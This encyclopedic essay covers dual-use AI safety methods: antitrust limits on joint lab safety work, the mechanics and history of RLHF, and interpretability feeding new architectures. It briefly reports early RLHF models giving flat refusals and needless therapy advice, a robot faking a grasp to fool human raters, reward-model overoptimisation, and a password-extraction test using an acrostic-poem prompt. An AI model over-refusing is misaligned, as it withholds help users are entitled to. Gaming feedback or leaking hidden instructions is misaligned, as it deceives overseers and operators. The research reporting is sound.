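# Dual-use AI safety techniques and the boundary between joint safety research and coordination on capabilities

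## What joint safety work is and why antitrust law cares about capabilities

Joint safety work is AI safety research, testing or information exchange that competing AI developers carry out together. Like any other dealing between rivals, it is subject to antitrust law, which protects competition between firms. A difficulty specific to AI is that many methods for making a system safer also improve its capabilities, such as reasoning, coding and planning. Developers compete mainly on these capabilities. A safety method that also makes a system more capable or easier to sell is a dual-use safety technique, and a capability gain that arises as a side effect of safety research is a capability spillover. Rivals who share a dual-use technique may be sharing part of what they sell, so they and their lawyers have to agree in advance on what the joint work may cover.

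In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, each ran its internal safety tests on the other's released models and published the results. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models. It checked whether a model would follow its operator's instructions when a user tried to override them, whether a user could trick it into ignoring its trained-in restrictions, how often it made up facts, and how often it behaved deceptively. In one test OpenAI put a secret password in the model's hidden instructions and tried to extract it with hostile prompts, including a request for an acrostic poem that would reveal it. Both Claude models and OpenAI's o3 got perfect scores. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*, Anthropic wanted to help the testing of models for misaligned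 behaviour mature as a field.

The two companies shared very little with each other. Each relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interrupted the tests. Apart from that, OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public API, the interface that outside developers use, and ran its own tools with minimal changes. This kind of testing does not require a company to hand over a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), its training methods or anything unreleased. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, raises the possibility that the two companies kept to public models because they feared regulators.

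Even so, some of the results reflected product quality as well as safety. In the tests for made-up facts, which restricted tools such as browsing, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and got more wrong. That trade-off matters to a business choosing an assistant. Anthropic's tests also gave OpenAI some confirmation that its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were its strongest, and OpenAI described reasoning as useful for both capabilities and safety. Because the models were already on sale and both companies published their results, neither learned much that a third competitor could not read. Testing unreleased models and keeping the results private would raise harder antitrust questions.

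### Other forms of joint work

Shared testing is the form with the best-known example, but there are several others. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a survey of how US antitrust law bears on AI developers, lists them:

- reporting safety incidents and near misses to each other, so that one lab's failure warns the rest
- exchanging alignment methods (ways of getting a model to act as its makers intend), evaluation metrics and working practices
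- pooling computing power, which lets smaller labs run heavy tests and keeps safety work from losing out when resources are short
- building models together for use in evaluation and benchmarking
- writing common technical standards
- agreeing to pause development when a model crosses a safety threshold

Customers would not notice some kinds of joint safety work, but a pause would determine when a product is released. Dual use matters most when labs exchange methods, because an alignment method is usually a way of training a model, and a lab that learns one from a rival can apply it to its own products.

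AI companies do some joint safety work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum supports independent research through an AI Safety Fund, and in March 2025 it announced a voluntary agreement for members to share information. Felstead found very few public details of how the sharing works. Felstead thinks a body like the Forum suits high-level principles, joint policy statements and some information sharing, whereas direct dealings between two labs allow binding commitments and hands-on exchange of technical expertise. Direct dealings also bring the labs' researchers closer to each other's unreleased work, which creates most of the legal risk.

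### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

The main US statute on agreements between competitors is the Sherman Act of 1890. Section 1 prohibits every "contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade", so a plaintiff has to prove that there was an agreement. A lab that decides alone to hold back a model has not made one, and courts have refused to find a violation merely because a few large firms watch each other and act alike. Working through an industry body does not avoid the statute, because members can still make an agreement through it.

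Nearly every contract restrains trade in some way, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints, which they identify in two main ways.

The first is the per se rule, which covers agreements between competitors to fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. Courts consider these agreements so likely to harm competition that they presume the harm without examining the effects in the particular case. Once the plaintiff has proved such an agreement, a good motive is no defence. In *United States v. Aiyer* (2022), a federal appeals court held that it "would have been legal error" to consider the claimed benefits of a price-fixing scheme. Felstead gives the example of two leading AI labs that agree not to sell their most safety-aligned models below a certain price, so that they can keep funding safety research. That agreement could fall under the per se rule even if the labs' motive was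 sincere.

Most other agreements, and most antitrust cases, come under the rule of reason. The court examines the agreement's purpose and effect and weighs its harm to competition against its benefits to competition. This depends heavily on facts such as what the firms sell, who else sells it, and what the agreement changed. Courts also use a shortened version, the "quick look", when anyone with a rudimentary grasp of economics could see that the arrangement would hurt customers. The choice of standard matters to a lab because the rule of reason lets it explain what the agreement was for, while a per se case is mostly about whether an agreement existed.

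The Justice Department can bring civil and criminal antitrust cases, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring civil ones. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Private businesses and individuals bring most antitrust suits, and they can recover three times their actual damages if they win. Reassurance from the federal agencies therefore protects a lab less than it may seem to, because a customer or a smaller competitor can still sue if the agencies decide not to.

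Neither standard depends on whether the work is "safety" or "capabilities". The price floor in Felstead's example is probably illegal despite its safety purpose, while a joint project to make models better at coding, with no safety purpose, may well be lawful if it produces something the partners could not have produced separately and leaves them competing afterwards. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote in *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985) that the rule of reason is the norm where firms combine their efforts and the cooperation makes them more productive. Congress has confirmed that standard for qualifying joint research in the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Under that standard, the court asks whether the agreement weakens rivalry, for instance by reducing what each partner is able or willing to do on its own to beat the other.

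Capabilities matter to antitrust law because labs compete on them. An agreement on how to format incident reports does not affect that competition, but an agreement that affects what the next model can do, or when it is released, may do so, whatever the project is called. The safety label has some practical value because it helps show what the partners were trying to achieve, and purpose is part of a rule-of-reason inquiry, but the label does not change which legal standard applies.

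### Building, limiting and learning plans

Coordination on capabilities takes three forms, and the law treats them differently.

Antitrust law can allow rivals to build capabilities together. Suppose two labs pool staff and computing power to train a model that grades other models' answers for honesty, and each then uses the grader to train its own products. Customers may gain because both labs' models improve and neither lab had to pay for the grader alone. They may also lose if each lab drops its own attempt and one of those attempts would have produced a better grader. A court would normally weigh these effects under the rule of reason.

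Rivals may limit capabilities together. The example that lawyers discuss most is a coordinated pause, which Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed in 2023. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities stops training it. Other developers then learn of the failure, stop work on similar models and resume only when the safety thresholds are met. Felstead goes through the four versions that Alaga and Schuett describe:

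| Version of the pause | How it works | Felstead's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Each lab decides alone, under public pressure | Little risk, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Labs promise one another to pause | Considerable risk of per se condemnation as a limit on output |
| Common auditor | Each lab signs with the same outside auditor and pauses when told that any lab's model has failed | May still work like a joint limit, with some argument for the rule of reason |
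| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | No violation |

The argument for the common auditor rests on *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a case about televised college football. The Supreme Court declined to apply the per se rule there because a sports league cannot offer its product unless the competitors agree on some rules. The analogy to AI is strained because AI developers have been releasing models for years without agreeing on a pause. Courts have also declined to apply the per se rule to types of arrangement they had little experience with, which may be the better argument for the labs, since no court has much experience with this one. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that a lawsuit filed in September 2026 already accuses those four companies of coordinating to slow AI development.

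The third form is learning each other's plans. A researcher might tell colleagues at a rival lab about a near miss and mention that it happened in a model due out in the spring, which can now run long software projects unaided. The rival then knows what is coming and roughly when, and can slow down or speed up its own work in response. Neither lab has promised anything about its future conduct, and courts usually judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, but the same exchange can also be evidence of an unspoken deal to hold back. This problem is hard to avoid in safety work because a warning about a dangerous capability is only useful if it describes the capability, so every competitor that receives the notice triggering a coordinated pause also learns what one lab's unreleased model can do.

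A single arrangement can combine these forms. In what is often called the Assist Clause, OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious and "value-aligned" project comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing unilaterally, but it would need the other lab's consent to assist, and Felstead argues that the two together could amount to an agreement to limit output. The charter is so vague about when the promise applies that it may never be tested.

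### The position in late 2026

In 2000 the FTC and the US Justice Department issued the *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*, which explained how they analysed joint ventures and set out "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, after a 3–2 vote at the FTC. Bloomberg Government's *FTC, DOJ Withdraw Guidance for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reported their objections that the guidelines took no account of newer technologies, including AI, and risked "creating safe harbors that have no basis in antitrust statutes". The withdrawal did not change the law. Morgan Lewis' *FTC and DOJ Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) reported that the agencies also cautioned against reading it as a change in how they would scrutinise collaborations.

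Andrew Ferguson, who had dissented from the withdrawal as a commissioner, later became chair of the FTC. On 23 February 2026, the FTC and the Justice Department asked the public to comment by 24 April on what new guidance should contain. In the FTC's announcement, Ferguson said the withdrawal had left "millions of businesses in the dark". In the Justice Department's, acting antitrust chief Omeed Assefi called procompetitive collaborations "not only permissible but also encouraged". The agencies' list of topics included algorithmic pricing and the sharing of information and data, but not AI safety. The agencies were still revising the guidelines in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and they appear not to have issued a replacement by early December.

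In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for restraint in developing the most advanced systems. He wanted the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*). Three days later OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, disclosed that the company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. According to Claims Journal, Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver and cited airlines as an example of rivals that help each other on safety. The Claims Journal article, *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), also described a Senate bill that would exempt some sharing of information about AI risks.

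AI companies also went further, asking Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, a request the Trump administration called "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). That request is consistent with Lehane's remark if the two concern different conduct. Under existing law, courts would probably apply the rule of reason to joint testing but might not apply it to a pact to slow down.

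Officials have endorsed neither. Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Another senior US official, quoted in Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, wanted to hear more about the proposed collaborations before deciding whether they were a problem. Some lawyers in private practice are less concerned. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes leave the labs more room for collective safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

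In November 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts about the hardest case, an agreement between AI firms to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities because safety requires it. It published their answers without names in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). They ranged from flat rejection of any special treatment to one that accepted an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination. Most respondents opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. Several favoured the business review letter, in which the Justice Department states its view of a specific proposal before the firms carry it out. One supporter of that route recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety.

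Respondents disagreed most sharply over whether safety can count as a benefit at all. Several thought the rule of reason could handle genuine safety cooperation. Another replied that the rule may not allow safety to offset harm to competition, because courts weigh that harm against benefits to competition, and a lower risk of catastrophe is not obviously such a benefit. This respondent cited *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that it protected the public from unsafe work. If that reading is right, labs defending a joint limit on capabilities would have to show that it gives buyers a better product or improves competition, not just that it makes a disaster less likely.

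## Training from human feedback: from safety method to product method

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people prefer. It is probably the clearest example of a dual-use safety technique. Researchers at OpenAI and at DeepMind, Google's AI lab, developed its modern form in 2017 as a joint safety project, and in 2022 OpenAI used it to make ChatGPT.

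### How the training works

A language model first learns to predict the next word of text from the internet. This gives it a lot of knowledge but does not train it to answer questions. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-3 responded to a question about a piece of code with a list of multiple-choice options. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used three steps to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that follows instructions.

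The first step was imitation. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to copy them.

In the second step the contractors compared answers. For each prompt they ranked between four and nine of the model's answers, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a single score. Training adjusts the reward model to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

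$$L(\theta) = -E_D\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y^+$ is the answer the rater preferred, $y^-$ is the one the rater liked less, and $D$ is the collection of comparisons. The reward model gives answer $y$ the score $r_\theta(x,y)$, where $\theta$ is the model's adjustable parameters. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ converts the gap between two scores into a probability that a rater will prefer the first answer. Chess ratings similarly use the gap between two players' points to predict who will win. The loss is low when the reward model gives a high probability to the choices raters made, and $E$ averages over the comparisons in $D$. Ranking nine answers yields 36 pairs and ranking four yields six, so the researchers gave each pair from a long ranking less weight.

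The third step is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. The model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make this quantity as large as possible:

$$E\left[r_\theta(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,E_{x\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi_\phi(x)\big]$$

The model in training is $\pi_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, and $\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The first average runs over prompts and the model's own answers to them. $\pi_0$ is the model as it stood at the end of the first step. The logarithm is a penalty, with weight $\beta$, that grows as the model makes an answer more likely than it was under $\pi_0$. Averaged over the model's answers, the logarithm equals the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far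 one probability distribution has moved from another. The last term, with weight $\gamma$, rewards the model for predicting ordinary text from its original training data, $D_{\text{pretrain}}$. Setting $\gamma$ to zero removes this term.

The penalty is needed because the reward model only approximates the raters, and a language model trained against it for long enough will find answers that the reward model overrates. Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a language model against one reward model and checked its answers with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the first kept giving higher scores than the second.

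Neither formula refers to safety. The reward model learns whatever the raters' choices have in common, so a developer could tell raters to pick the funnier answer, or the one more likely to sell a subscription, and run the same code. The penalty only keeps the model in the region where the scores are reliable, which is just as useful for training a model to write advertisements.

### A harmless answer and a helpful one

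Suppose a user asks how to get mould off bathroom tiles and mentions having bleach and an ammonia-based cleaner. Answer A declines to discuss household chemicals and suggests calling a professional. Answer B explains how to use diluted bleach with the window open and warns the user never to mix it with the ammonia cleaner because the mixture gives off toxic gas.

An untrained reward model might score both answers at 0, which means a 50% chance that a rater prefers B and a loss of about 0.69. Raters looking for the more helpful answer choose B, so training pushes B's score up and A's down, say to 1.5 and −0.5. The gap of 2 corresponds to an 88% chance that a rater prefers B, and the loss falls to about 0.13.

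Suppose the language model initially gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, for an average score of −0.1. If it moves to giving B 90% of the time, its average score rises to 1.3, and the KL divergence is about 1.15. Bai and colleagues set the weight of their penalty at 0.001, so the penalty for this move would be about 0.001, against a gain of 1.4. (They suspected they could have done without the penalty.) With a weight of 1, the best balance between score and penalty would be to give B only about 65% of the time.

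If the developer instead asks raters to pick the less harmful answer, many will choose A, because a refusal cannot poison anyone. The same training calculation then teaches the model to refuse.

Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that a reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other. Some of their early models recommended therapy whenever a user expressed any displeasure. They thought a flat refusal probably earned a very good harmlessness score and was easy to learn, because the model only had to recognise a harmful request. Their instructions made the problem worse by asking raters to pick the *more* harmful answer on hostile prompts, so the model could learn what to avoid but not what an excellent reply looks like. They partly fixed this fault in the safety training by using a larger share of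 helpfulness prompts, which also make for a better product.

### From backflips to InstructGPT

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues worked with simulated robots and Atari games rather than language. They wanted to train systems towards goals that people can recognise but cannot easily express as a formula. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices and used it to train the agent. About 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, taught a simulated robot to do backflips. On a set of standard robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as ordinary training with access to the true score.

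Other researchers had already trained agents on human ratings. This method worked at a larger scale and lower cost because people had to judge less than 1% of what the agent did. The paper estimated that the human labour for an Atari game cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Any developer with a hard-to-specify task could use the method, whether or not the task was related to safety.

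Both labs presented the project as safety research. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) described it as a step towards safe AI and credited DeepMind's safety team as a partner. The two organisations planned to keep collaborating on long-term safety. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) argued that such research should be open and collaborative so that good practices would spread. Both accounts also described failures. One robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object, and a Pong agent whose human feedback stopped too early learned to rally forever instead of trying to win. Although there is no reason to doubt the safety purpose, a contract limiting the two labs to "safety research" would have allowed the entire project, including the part that later became valuable in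 products.

The commercial value became clear with InstructGPT. Raters preferred the answers of its 1.3-billion-parameter version to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included worked examples. The additional training for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for the kinds of requests OpenAI's customers sent, this training increased helpfulness more than making a model a hundred times larger.

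A model that raters prefer is not necessarily better at reasoning or coding. On some standard tests, including reading comprehension and translation, the trained model initially did worse than GPT-3, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. Adding the $\gamma$ term recovered most of the loss. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic found that small models did much worse after RLHF, while their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better on tests without worked examples and equally well on tests with them. Training on ordinary conversation also improved the programming of models already specialised in code. They left open whether RLHF teaches new skills or mostly brings out existing ones. The distinction may matter little for competition between labs, since customers pay for what a model does when they ask.

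InstructGPT was safer in some respects. On tasks where the answer should come only from the supplied text, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3. But when told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The researchers had prioritized helpfulness to the user during training, so the model followed instructions better, including harmful ones.

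### From human raters to checkable answers

Later methods kept the training loop but changed the source of the reward. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic had a model, rather than a person, judge which of two answers was less harmful according to written principles. This is cheaper than hiring raters, and a developer can change the principles without collecting new human judgements. Anthropic's earlier models often gave canned refusals to sensitive questions. The new ones almost never did, and usually gave a considered, harmless answer. Anthropic wanted this both for safety, because a model should be open about its reasoning, and for practical reasons, because evasive assistants are less helpful.

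A second change was to grade the reasoning as well as the result. A grader that learns only from final answers will approve a solution in which two mistakes cancel out. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), OpenAI researchers had people mark each step of a model's solutions to maths problems, and trained a grader on those marks. The researchers argued that this was safer because it rewards reasoning that people have endorsed, whereas rewarding results alone may teach a model to exploit the scoring. It also produced better results on maths problems. They called this a *negative* alignment tax, and hoped it would encourage other developers to adopt the method.

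OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* announced a safety benefit and a performance gain together. But as one reader noted in reply to a forum post of it, the experiments measured capabilities and supported the safety claim only by analogy. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) simply lists grading each step among the ways to strengthen a model, and puts the gain at about 8% over grading final answers.

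Step grading may not have been necessary for that gain. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions about how well the data cover the possible solutions, learning from final results is statistically no harder than learning from graded steps, apart from a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. That factor could still be large in a long task. The paper also shows that a developer who can check answers can derive good step grades without human markers. One way is to have the model finish a problem many times from a given point and see whether a particular step makes a correct answer more likely.

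The third change was to drop the learned reward model wherever a program can check the work. The model being trained makes several attempts at a maths or coding problem, and a program compares each answer with the known solution or runs the code against tests. In the simplest version, a correct attempt earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and training favours the attempts that beat the group's average. If every attempt fails, none beats the average, so some developers also grade individual steps so that the model can learn from failed attempts. Program-checked rewards take the method about as far from its original safety purpose as it can go, because they no longer contain any human preference about behaviour.

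Developers now combine these sources of reward. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported in January 2025 that it had trained its R1 model using automatic checks for maths and code, then a further round that added reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It had also tried step grading, but found that the benefit did not justify the extra computing at scale. DeepSeek therefore chose the variant that produced capability with less computing over the one with the stronger safety argument.

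Reward models are still needed for qualities that a program cannot check, such as tone or when to refuse, and in these models helpfulness and harmlessness still conflict. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compares reward models trained for helpfulness, for harmlessness and for both, and finds that the mixed models do not consistently perform nearly as well as the specialised ones. The harmlessness models were better at giving low scores to answers that looked helpful but were misleading or imprecise. Data that a lab collected purely for safety could therefore help it build a more reliable product, and rivals that share such data could be improving each other's products.

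### Was the work good for safety?

In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT's release, Paul Christiano defended the RLHF work he had done at OpenAI as a necessary first step. He argued that more ambitious proposals for supervising AI also involve learning from expensive human judgement, and that researchers could not study where the basic method fails until somebody had built it. He thought RLHF mattered little to profits at that point, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that other people would have developed it anyway as its commercial importance grew. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

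Christiano's critics argued that RLHF was almost the only important difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft. One critic estimated that it had drawn about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano thought the free chat window and better underlying models explained more of ChatGPT's success. He accepted the $10 billion figure as plausible once the critic clarified that it was out of a worldwide total of $200–500 billion. But he estimated that releasing ChatGPT had sped up progress by one to four weeks, while the critic thought it was closer to eight to sixteen.

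Christiano's claim about profits looks weak in hindsight. UBS analysts estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users by January 2023, two months after its release. The New York Times' *The Secret Ingredient of ChatGPT Is Human Advice* compared it with Galactica, a chatbot that Meta had withdrawn, two weeks before ChatGPT came out, because it invented facts. The two used the same fundamental technology, but OpenAI had refined its model with human feedback. Jan Leike, who had moved from DeepMind to OpenAI, gave an account that partly supports both sides. He said ChatGPT was not fundamentally more capable than models that developers had been able to use for almost a year, but was better aligned with what people wanted from it and easier to access.

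None of this evidence separates the effect of reinforcement learning from that of the rest of the training. The newspaper's "human feedback" includes example answers that workers wrote for the model to imitate, and imitation is the substitute Christiano had in mind. The InstructGPT experiments are better evidence because they compared the stages directly. Imitation clearly improved on GPT-3, and reinforcement learning clearly improved on imitation. Critics also cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, blaming its hostile replies in February 2023 on a lack of RLHF. But that account of its training was an outsider's guess, and Microsoft may just have trained it badly. Imitation could probably have produced a popular chatbot, though it might have been harder to prevent replies that embarrassed the company.

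The investment figure is harder to test. Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* credited billions from Microsoft with helping to build the technology, so at least some of the money helped cause ChatGPT's success rather than resulting from it. OpenAI's staff did not expect the success. Willison (2025) recalls a Forbes report that they were unimpressed with the chatbot and that the company nearly shelved it. It is therefore hard to blame researchers in 2017 for failing to predict the outcome, though the effect was just as large.

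The claim that others would have done the work anyway has held up better. In 2022 Google was using human judgements to train its LaMDA dialogue model, although without reinforcement learning, and other developers adopted RLHF once its value was clear. Training on checkable answers does not require preference research. The critics replied that between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT the only other capabilities-focused lab to build an RLHF system was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

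The disagreement is therefore about timing. Christiano accepted that doing something sooner has real effects, and his case for the safety benefit depends on early RLHF having let researchers move on to harder problems sooner. The critics could likewise argue that it brought products sooner. His answer was that the safety field gained a head start while the method had little commercial value, and that companies would have built it themselves once it became valuable. That answer would be stronger if companies had needed several years to catch up with published research, but OpenAI had done much of the research itself and had customers' prompts to train on before ChatGPT existed.

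## Interpretability, oversight and research-automation tools that improve models

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. It can improve models in three ways. A finding can suggest a new design, a diagnosis can show developers what to change in the data or training, and a signal from inside the model can serve as a training target. The best-known example of a new design began with a safety paper Anthropic published in March 2022.

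### Induction heads

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most are transformers, in which components called attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies induction heads, which are attention heads that complete repeated patterns. If "Okafor" came after "Maria" earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Okafor" the next time "Maria" appears.

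Two heads in different layers do this together. The first marks each token with the token that came before it, so "Okafor" carries the mark "Maria". When "Maria" comes up again, the second, the induction head, finds the token with that mark and copies it. This works even on random sequences, so the model cannot be relying on memorised pairs.

The researchers analysed 34 transformers during training and disabled an attention head in each of more than 50,000 tests. Induction heads formed early, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Over the same period, the models became much better at in-context learning, which is using earlier text to predict later text. The tests showed that the heads caused most of this ability in small models, but the evidence for large models was mostly correlational.

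Anthropic's researchers wanted to reverse-engineer large models for safety reasons, and they thought that studying one abrupt change in training might help with dangerous behaviour that also appears abruptly. But they had also proposed an explanation for in-context learning, one of the most useful abilities of language models, which lets a user show a model a few examples and have it do a new task without retraining.

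### The H3 architecture

Attention takes a lot of computation on long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. State space models avoid this by carrying forward a fixed-size summary, but in 2022 they were worse at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two small tests to investigate why. It cited the Anthropic paper's argument that the ability to solve such tasks accounts for most in-context learning. In one test, the model has to produce the token that followed a special marker. In the other, associative recall, the model sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3" and then a letter, and has to produce the matching number.

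Existing state space models did badly on both, so the researchers designed a layer, H3, to solve them. H3 has one memory for the most recent tokens and another that can hold a token for the rest of the text. For example, if "a" is followed by 3, the layer stores the 3 in its long-term memory and outputs it when "a" appears again, which is close to what the two attention heads do.

The table gives test scores for two-layer models, and perplexity for 125-million-parameter models trained on web text. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.

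| Design | Marker test (%) | Recall test (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (older state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces (older state space model) | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100 | 100 | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

On a longer recall test described in *H3* (Fu, Dao et al., 2023), the older designs scored 20.1% and 27.1%, while H3 scored 99.1%.

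For a text of $N$ tokens, the work of relating tokens to one another grows as $N^2$ with attention and as $N\log N$ with H3. Going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 multiplies attention's work by 100 and H3's by about 13. State space models still ran slower than transformers on real chips until the same researchers wrote software that used the hardware better. Their hybrid models, which kept two attention layers, then generated text 2.4 times faster than transformers. The hybrids they trained, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, had lower perplexity than transformers of the same size.

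It is less clear how much of this came from interpretability. The researchers credited associative recall to a different source. Also, once a model had two attention layers, H3 was only 0.2 points better than an older design that had failed both tests.

### Whether the gain lasted

AI safety researchers discussed the paper online as a possible example of their field speeding up capabilities. One replied that other papers had also credited interpretability, but that as far as he knew none had produced a real advance, especially not one that held up in larger models. He added that almost every attempt to build extra structure into neural networks eventually loses to simpler designs with more computing power.

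That was a reasonable view at the time, but H3 had successors. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, let the model decide from each token what to keep in memory and what to drop. They based this on intuitions from two small tests, one of them the induction-head task, and adapted H3's layout. Tri Dao had worked on both designs. Then Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, improved on Mamba's second version with this rule for updating the memory:

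$$S_t=\alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\big(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\big)+\beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Here $S_t$ is the memory after token $t$, a matrix that associates keys with values, $k_t$ is a key, $v_t$ is the value to store under it, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The factor $\alpha_t$, between 0 and 1, fades the whole memory and comes from Mamba-2. The terms with $\beta_t$ use the "delta rule", which dates from 1960, to replace what the memory held under one key.

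Both parts mattered in tests that required finding a fact in a long text. When the fact was a simple passkey in 8,000 tokens, the delta rule alone succeeded 98.8% of the time, Mamba-2 30.4%, and the combination 91.8%. When it was a number in 4,000 tokens of harder text, the delta rule alone succeeded 18.6% of the time, Mamba-2 56.2%, and the combination 92.2%.

The combined layer, Gated DeltaNet, is now in some of the strongest models with downloadable weights. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists eleven of these models as of September 2026. Three of them, all Qwen3.8 models, use Gated DeltaNet. Two others, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, use Kimi Delta Attention, which *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes as a finer-grained version because it fades different parts of the memory at different rates. Kimi (2026) reports that K3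 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the largest H3 model.

At least some of this line of work therefore seems to have survived scaling, but the interpretability contribution is still modest. None of the eleven models uses H3, all of them keep some form of attention, and Tan and colleagues caution that their comparison does not show that any attention design makes a model better. Older recurrent networks also had gates that controlled forgetting. The 2022 work's lasting contribution seems to be a good diagnosis of what computationally efficient models lacked, and the main benefit is probably less computation on long texts. The survey covers only published designs, so it does not show what closed models use.

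This delay complicates joint research between rivals. In March 2022 nobody could have predicted which product the finding would improve, and the companies that now use later work based on it had no part in the original research.

### The debate over publishing

The H3 discussion turned into a debate about whether interpretability researchers should publish at all. Those who favoured withholding research argued that more people work on capabilities than on alignment, and that capabilities are easier to improve, so a general insight will probably help capabilities first. One of them proposed studying narrower subjects, such as what a model values, and publishing only the results relevant to safety.

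Others thought that barriers to publication would do more harm than occasional spillover into capabilities, because the field is young and needs many contributors. A narrow project can also miss problems nobody has thought of yet. One participant pointed out that if capabilities are easier to improve, there may already be many ways to do it, so one more would add little, whereas a single workable idea could matter a lot for alignment.

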